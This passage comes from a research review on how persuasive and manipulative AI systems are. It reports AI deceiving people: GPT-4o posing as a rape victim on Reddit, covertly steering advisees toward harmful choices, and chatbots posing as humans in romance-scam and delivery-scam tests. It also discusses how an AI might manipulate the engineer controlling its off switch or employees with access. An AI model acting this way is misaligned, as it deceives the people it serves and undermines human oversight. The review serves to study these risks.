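| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was excellent at choosing what to disclose when it could see the target's mental state, but very poor when it had to work that out for itself. When the mental state was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. The humans did better, which is some evidence for the cunning argument, although they still failed in most games.

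Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed ones. These results come from few games. Moore and colleagues kept 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with people's own values, mostly excluding games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the values the target was supposed to have. The 94% figure comes from 17 of 18 games. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3 still beat human persuaders in that condition, but its gain from seeing the target's mind was no longer significant.

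### Persuading without asking

With people playing assigned roles, o3 asked less than one question every two games in the hidden condition and still won about half the games. Human targets were easier to persuade because they volunteered what they wanted to know. They could also choose the persuader's favourite when two options suited them equally well, whereas the program stuck to its first choice.

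Moore and colleagues also calculated that, after these conversations, the program would have accepted the persuader's proposal in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was human or o3. Judged by their assigned values and all the facts, the people's choices were never worse than the program's and were better 19% of the time, so this result doesn't mean that the people were fooled.

People with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change someone's mind this way by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument it could make to anybody without knowing what they believed. Human persuaders hardly asked questions in these games either, which suggests that people can take into account what someone else thinks and wants but often don't bother.

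Moore and colleagues think o3 relied on associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them. They accept that it may instead have had trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with such an unhelpful partner. o3 came out in April 2025, and much more capable models have been released since, so its 6% is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The finding that a persuader can succeed without a detailed model of its target should hold for longer. It means that an AI that is bad at working out what people think may still be good at persuading them.

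An AI's ability to ask questions also matters less if it already has the answers. An assistant that can read someone's email and months of their chats is closer to the condition where information about the person is revealed than to the one where it is hidden.

### Does personal data help?

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. When human and AI opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. The paper also expresses this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate. (Odds of 1.81 to 1 are a 64.4%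 chance.)

This result compares GPT-4, given personal data, with a human who had none, as Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. It therefore combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, though *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes it as the effect of giving a model its opponent's details. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference in that comparison too, but they had made a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), the data raises the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so it may have helped a lot or not at all.

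Other studies also disagree about whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. *Tailored Truths* cites a study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4's political messages worked equally well with and without personal details. It also cites one by Tappin and colleagues, in which targeting by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), some large studies find that personalising adds little to a strong generic prompt.

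Studies disagree partly because they compare personalised messages with different things. A personalised message can easily beat a bland one, but a good generic argument already appeals to reasons that most people share, so personal details have less to add. In a study of 835 people by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's personalised texts changed political attitudes no more than a neutral text did. The study had no generic AI message for comparison, so it can't show whether the personal details made the texts more or less persuasive.

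The format may also matter, since most studies use a single written message, while Salvi's participants debated over several rounds. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalisation may give a bigger advantage in dialogue. This is plausible because a model can return to whatever the other person cares about. But people also reveal their objections as they argue, which could make data collected about them beforehand less useful.

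Personal data can also backfire if it's wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), correctly personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a personalised message gains 3 points over a generic one when the guess about the reader is right, and loses 4 when it's wrong. Personalising then helps on average only if the guess is right more than about 57% of the time. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. A manipulator who relied on Llama's guesses about gender would gain an average of about 2.2 points with men and lose half a point with women.

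### How much does a manipulator need to know?

Most manipulation probably requires only general knowledge of how people behave and a few useful facts about the target. A scammer pretending to call from your bank, for instance, gains much more from knowing which bank you use than from a personality profile. Experiments on personalisation mostly test tailoring to traits and demographics, so they may underestimate how useful it is to know the name of someone's manager or which invoice is due on Friday. An AI can look up such facts without any theory of mind.

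A manipulator in a conversation can also correct its mistakes. If flattery fails, it can try urgency, and it only has to notice which one worked.

Broad regularities are less useful when the manipulator needs to persuade one particular person. An approach that works on one stranger in a thousand can make a fraudster rich, but it's nearly worthless if a single wary engineer controls the off switch. To plan the right approach in advance, an AI would need a model of that engineer comparable to the copy of KataGo that attackers practised on. A digital twin whose answers correlate with the real person's at 0.20 is far less accurate than that. Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that an advanced system would build much better twins. The improvement in forecasting average effects makes that more believable, but it doesn't guarantee similar progress in predicting individuals, because some of what a person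 does next may depend on things they have never written down.

Few organisations depend on just one person, though. Suppose any of 50 employees could give an AI the access it wants, and a generic approach has a 2% chance of working on each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The AI needn't know in advance which employee will be persuaded. The employees can reduce that chance by warning each other after the first suspicious message.

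## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

AI systems are more persuasive than people in short text conversations. Systems from 2025 and early 2026 changed strangers' political opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, apparently because they made more claims in each conversation. Outside experiments, there is little sign that AI is changing minds on a large scale, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

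Most of these studies measure persuasion as a percentage-point shift. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. The shift is how far their average agreement moves compared with a control group, whose members usually talk about something else.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuasion so far. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total.

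In the first three, paid participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether it was a person or an AI. The AI was one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a topic unrelated to politics.

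The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to people who argue for a living or a title.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
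| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, plus about £10 per conversation; 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament had started with 1,154 people and narrowed the field over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

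The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among people who started out opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's ability in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, was estimated at 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Each estimate rests on only about 13 conversations, and the method pulls unusual results towards the group's average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's ability. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but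 about 16 would have been by chance if all the humans had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

The chat rules may have slowed the humans down. Unlike real campaigners, they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. The ban on pasting also stopped them from using an AI. The experiments didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone talking to a friend.

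### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

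After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their own persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The table uses a slightly different comparison for the uncoached debaters.)

Slowing the AI worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI had averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second. The researchers made some of the AI persuaders keep their messages about as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending each one. The models kept missing their word limit, so the team reset it every day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations against a goal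 of 54, its new limit would be 50.

This handicap reduced the shift the AI produced by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference between them was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

At the same length and speed, the best humans were about as persuasive as the AI. This is decent evidence of human social skill, and it slightly supports the cunning argument. But this parity would be little help to humans in a real contest, because an AI trying to change someone's mind would have no reason to type slowly. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which matters more.

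### Pennies for Save the Children

People can agree with a stranger in a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did. People also rated it as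 more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real giving. AppcoUK's figures, which work out at about £36.50 per donor, support this objection. Participants were also giving away money they had just received, which is easy to do, and the canvassers were typing to strangers, which is presumably not how they usually raise money. The study does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say they believe, but how well it would do at getting people to sign up for a year's direct debit is unknown.

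*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 14,779 British adults in which one conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. Signing a petition takes little effort, but people do have to put their names on it.

### More claims in less time

The handicap experiment suggests that the AI was more persuasive than people because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the handicap and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

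The handicap also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it, each by almost 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points, and it seemed more human to them than before.

An earlier study found that facts work better than psychological technique. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with British adults. They told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points on average, and those told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and other approaches did less well than facts and evidence. "Moral reframing", which appeals to the listener's own values, and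 "deep canvassing", which relies on careful listening, did worse than no strategy at all, although campaigners and psychologists take both methods seriously.

In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the handicapped AI in 2026, which made 25 fewer claims, should have been 7.5 points less persuasive, but the drop was only 4.2 points. Although the comparison is rough because the models and conditions differed, it suggests that later claims add less persuasion than earlier ones.

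The 2025 study also found that persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Using personal details about the listener added less than half a point.

Training aimed at persuasion made more difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. For each response, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions. However, the model choosing the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on an expensive model. A person can also think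 of several replies and pick one, but can't write 12 complete replies in a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and consistently found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. This may be because a model that has to keep producing facts starts to run out of true ones.

In the 2026 experiments, listeners didn't seem to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims persuaded about as well as true ones and left people feeling just as well informed. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

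Nobody knows yet why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, so the AI wouldn't have to ask questions to find out which one that is. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without evaluating the claims on it.

The last possibility makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, but 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. People could check any one of these claims but not all of them, and a persuader who knows this is relying on their inability to keep up.

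### Arguing back

Persuasion also depends on the listener. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial stated opinion, so the two groups differed only in who they thought their partner was.

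People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino traces this to a belief that arguing with an AI is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. When you try to win over a friend who disagrees with you, you remind yourself why you hold your view, but people seem not to make that effort with an AI.

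Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, though you might expect people to be more careful with a machine than with a person. However, few people care deeply about the best time to exercise, and they may argue harder over politics or money.

If Tomaino is right, AI has two advantages that could add up. Its long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, and knowing they're talking to an AI may make them less inclined to voice any. The results of the 2026 contest probably reflect only part of the second advantage, because nobody told participants what they were talking to.

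### How AI overtook people

Only a few years ago, AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which GPT-4's political messages worked about as well as those of professional consultants.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The gap was 0.02 in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individuals typically vary. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small, and a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

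The results behind that average varied widely. About three-quarters of the variation was beyond what chance would produce, so AI probably did better in some studies and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the topic and the format together explained most of this variation. But with only 12 results, three factors can fit the data well even if they have little real effect.

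Still, differences in format and models probably explain why newer studies favour AI. Seven of the 12 results came from single written messages, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model. An AI's speed hardly matters when a human can spend an afternoon on a 200-word message, but it does in a live chat, where the human has about a minute and a half to reply.

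A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand first made many researchers take AI conversation seriously. People discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. The study didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, as Linch notes, but earlier attempts to change such beliefs had done much worse. GPT-4 was arguing for the truth, but Costello and other researchers have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

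In a 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate in an upcoming national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts usually do, and that facts and evidence again accounted for most of the persuasion. A presidential election is a hard test of persuasion because most voters have already heard the arguments. But the participants had agreed to listen, unlike an advert's audience.

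### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used several anonymous accounts to post AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Users credit the comments that change their minds, which provides a rough measure of persuasiveness.

According to Linch, the model was GPT-4o, and it did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. In a more ordinary test, where OpenAI had paid people to rate arguments of this kind, GPT-4o did better than only about 78%.

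The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had come to argue with other people and hadn't consented to an experiment. Some of them may have confided in or deferred to a person who didn't exist. They found out only because the researchers told the moderators afterwards. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

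The 98% figure comes from an abandoned study and is hard to interpret. People on that forum are asking to be persuaded, which makes them easier to persuade than most. The results also don't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of invented suffering. By the definitions used here, even a true argument is at least partly manipulation if the AI making it pretends to be a rape victim.

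Linch thinks the deceit makes the result more informative. Ethics committees stop researchers from letting an AI lie in the usual experiments, but they wouldn't restrain an AI that was trying to take power, or a criminal using an AI. If Linch is right, the usual experiments underestimate what current models could do without those rules.

### Little sign of it in elections

If AI is more persuasive than the best human persuaders, we would expect someone to be using it to win elections. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of this in the November 2026 US midterms and found almost none.

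Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by the adverts should have favoured the Republicans. Foreign influence operations haven't done much better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

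The adverts are weak evidence because a video made with AI can't respond to viewers. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli's better evidence is about chatbots that hold text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

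In mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter far more than how persuasive the message is. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. Even if each of those 17,000 conversations moved opinion by 13 points, as in the laboratory, average opinion among all the voters texted would move by only 0.22 points. An advert that reached half the voters and moved them by half a point would shift the average slightly more, by 0.25 points.

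Simon makes the same argument about attention, which he considers harder to get than agreement. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is useful but not revolutionary. Generating the AI's text costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the money must go toward finding people to read it. In experiments, researchers pay participants for their attention, and even that may not be enough. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, cites a case from a Science news feature in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

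The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from their first three experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

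A campaign whose chatbot moves voters by 13 points in private doesn't keep them there once its opponents send their own. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's political habits more than it changes them, partly because most people will still read very little political news. Mercier, who thinks propaganda has nearly always failed, would presumably agree.

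In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI was between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly enough to include building relationships and movements. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch observes that software companies adopted AI very fast once it could do much of a programmer's work, but fields that depend on persuasion seem to be adopting it only as fast as other office jobs. If AI were much better at selling than salespeople, sales departments should have noticed and adopted it faster.

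### When people start the conversation

The sceptics are probably right about elections so far. Their arguments are weaker when someone has already chosen to talk to an AI.

A campaign that texts strangers struggles to get their attention, but hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week and ask for its view. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit. Without being told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of the popular human comments on the same questions.

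This is less worrying than it sounds, because the 40 techniques include encouragement and logical argument, so any reply that gives a reason counts as using one. The more useful finding is that the models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies, compared with 23% for the humans. Even without instructions, chatbots favour the style that worked best in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite studies in which ordinary conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views.

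There is another reason campaign chatbots may be a poor guide to how persuasive AI can be. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaigns give them approved material and instructions for dealing with voters. One candidate who used them, Ace Parsi in West Virginia, mainly wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening. That may be good politics, but it differs from the method that beat the debaters, which was to present a large number of facts.

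Whether persuasion fades matters a great deal when a vote is months away, but much less when a decision is immediate. A person who signs a document, sends money or shares a password during the conversation can't undo it by changing their mind ten months later. For longer-lasting beliefs, talking to the same AI every day might keep renewing the effect, or people might get used to it, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

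Rivals can only answer arguments they know about. Voters hear from both parties, but someone who asks an assistant whether to trust a colleague hears only from the assistant. Even in public contests, rival campaigns may rent their AI from the same few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that those companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

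The lack of visible successes is also only moderate evidence that there aren't any. The Zurich accounts were among the most persuasive on a busy forum, and their readers didn't expose them. But pollsters and sales managers would probably notice an effect that was both large and widespread. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of bad actors using it to produce content for influence operations, but says that such cases don't show how effective the influence was.

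Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. AI is arguably already superhuman at persuasion in narrow text debates. Linch takes superhuman persuasion to mean an AI clearly better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and thinks current systems are well short of that but could reach it soon.

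An AI might not need exceptional persuasive skill to manipulate someone. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, although it couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. In its example, an AI tells someone that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, and supplies the evidence. Nobody has tested this with a real adviser. But the AI would be talking in private to someone who already relied on it, and it might only need that person to make one decision, to stop listening to the adviser.

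## Can an AI get people to act against their own interests?

People who change their minds about a policy, or give a charity part of a £1 bonus, lose almost nothing by it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such low-stakes choices are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams with the help of simple software.

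They argue that machines beat people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. They think persuasion depends a lot on chance, no matter who is speaking, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone could be. They leave open how much to allow for human persuaders' limited patience, which matters because an AI never gets bored or needs sleep.

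A proper test of the prediction would need trained humans to compare with the AI, and targets who stand to lose something. Hardly any experiment has both, mainly because ethics committees won't let researchers take participants' money or property.

### An adviser with a secret aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people take advice from GPT-4o, which in some cases was secretly working against them. Each participant imagined being someone with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or handling a conflict with a close friend, and saw four possible solutions, one that suited the imagined person and three that would harm them. The harmful products, for example, were a suspicious bargain available only for pre-order, one that cost too much, and one that looked cheap but came with a subscription. Participants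 scored the options, exchanged at least ten messages with GPT-4o, and then scored the options again.

Some participants used a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to help them. A second version had a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. A third version had the same aim and was also given a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

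| Change after the conversation | Helpful adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28% or 36% | 61% or 62% | 60% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

(The paper gives two different figures for some of the financial results.)

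The list of techniques made little difference. Most people thought the manipulative advisers were helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the adviser with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had the techniques. Nobody said this about the honest adviser.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the participants were spending imaginary money on unnamed products they couldn't look up. Many people switched to harmful options even with the helpful adviser, which suggests that some were just unsure which option was best. Sabour and colleagues also didn't compare the AI with a human manipulator, such as a salesman on commission, who might have done as well or better, so the experiment can't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It does suggest that people often fail to notice when an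 adviser they have chosen to consult is working for someone else.

### Phishing by email, text and phone

In a phishing message, the sender poses as somebody trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. Researchers have compared AI with human experts at this.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared GPT's emails with ones people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting readers' mental shortcuts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a similar test on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their AI first searched the web for facts about each person and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

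| Emails | Clicked, 2023 | Clicked, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI and humans together | 43–81% | 56% |

AI therefore went from well behind the human experts to level with them in about a year, although the two studies used different people and emails. The tie is also uncertain, because with about 25 people in each group, chance could hide a difference of more than 25 points in either direction.

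Text messages gave a similar result. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the human-written ones. The true difference could be anything from 3 percentage points in the humans' favour to 16 in GPT-4's. The subject of the message seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. People said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs, but less than 20% of those about their hobbies or social media.

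So far, this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI matched trained people but didn't clearly beat them. But the models tested are old, and AI only overtook expert debaters in text conversations later. A single email also gives an AI little chance to use its speed or patience. Clicking a link is only the first step in a fraud, and many people who click would still stop before typing in their password.

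Phone fraud requires a live conversation. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues built voice agents that could carry out common phone scams from start to finish, including navigating a bank's website. A researcher played a gullible victim, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents could fool anyone. Sanket Badhe later got models to conduct whole scam calls by dividing the job into parts that each looked harmless.

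Criminals have also used AI to imitate people the victim knows. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million. He had been suspicious of the first email, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He clearly acted against his employer's interests, but people planned the fraud and used AI mainly to disguise themselves.

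### A week with a new friend

Romance-baiting scams, a kind of romance fraud that ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment, take weeks or months. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run many of them from guarded compounds, using workers they have trafficked and threatened.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and chat with them, mostly from scripts. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their messages or draft replies. None of them described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. When it was time to take the money, the gangs handed the victim to senior human staff, because a mistake at that point would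 waste weeks of work.

The researchers then tested whether an AI could do the friendship part alone. They told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two people on WhatsApp over seven days. Only one was a person, and the other was an agent built mostly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. To seem human, the agent made typing mistakes, waited before replying, went offline at night and sometimes started a conversation itself. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

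The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. According to Gressel and colleagues, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's (apparently ten people and four). One volunteer called the AI's companionship "almost addictive". Another suspected it was an AI because its answers were so caring, but believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When it forgot somebody's name, it blamed a bad memory, and people accepted that too.

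This is the best evidence here against Narayanan and Kapoor, but not very strong evidence. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a professional fraudster has had months of practice and may face a beating for missing a quota. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, so some volunteers may just have preferred one of the apps. Installing a free app for a friend is also only a small sacrifice.

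The AI's advantage may also have come from its patience, which Narayanan and Kapoor weren't sure how to count. Its messages were short, but it always seemed interested and kept the conversation going. Their prediction may still hold if they exclude patience by treating people's lack of it as a minor limitation, but a lonely person being courted by an AI would still be exposed to its patience.

### What cheap conversation changes

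A criminal doesn't need an AI that is better than the best human fraudster, because an AI can talk to far more people. If a scam works on 1% of people, an AI that tries it on 100,000 will have 1,000 victims.

A conversation is worth having, from the criminal's point of view, if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the target pays, V is how much they pay, and c is what the conversation costs. Suppose the scam brings in $70 and a human worker's time costs $2 per conversation. Then p has to be above about 2.9%. If the conversation costs 1.5 cents, it only has to be above 0.02%, or about one person in 4,700.

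The 1.5 cents comes from Squire (2026), *I Do Intend to Deliver*, which tested whether ten current models would run a common Facebook Marketplace scam, in which a seller offers something for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The models played a seller of free patio furniture with a $70 delivery fee. Squire told them to get the money up front and discourage buyers from collecting the furniture, but never used the word "scam" in the instructions. Each model also played the buyer, with personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, including the buyer's side.

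The buyer paid in advance in 61% of conversations. That figure doesn't apply to humans, because the buyers were models whose instructions told them what would make them pay and that they were in a simulation. Squire measured whether models were willing to play the seller, and eight of the ten did so almost every time. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Muse often warned the buyer, but some buyers took the warning for a prompt injection and ignored it. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed to take payment on delivery, which made the deal honest.

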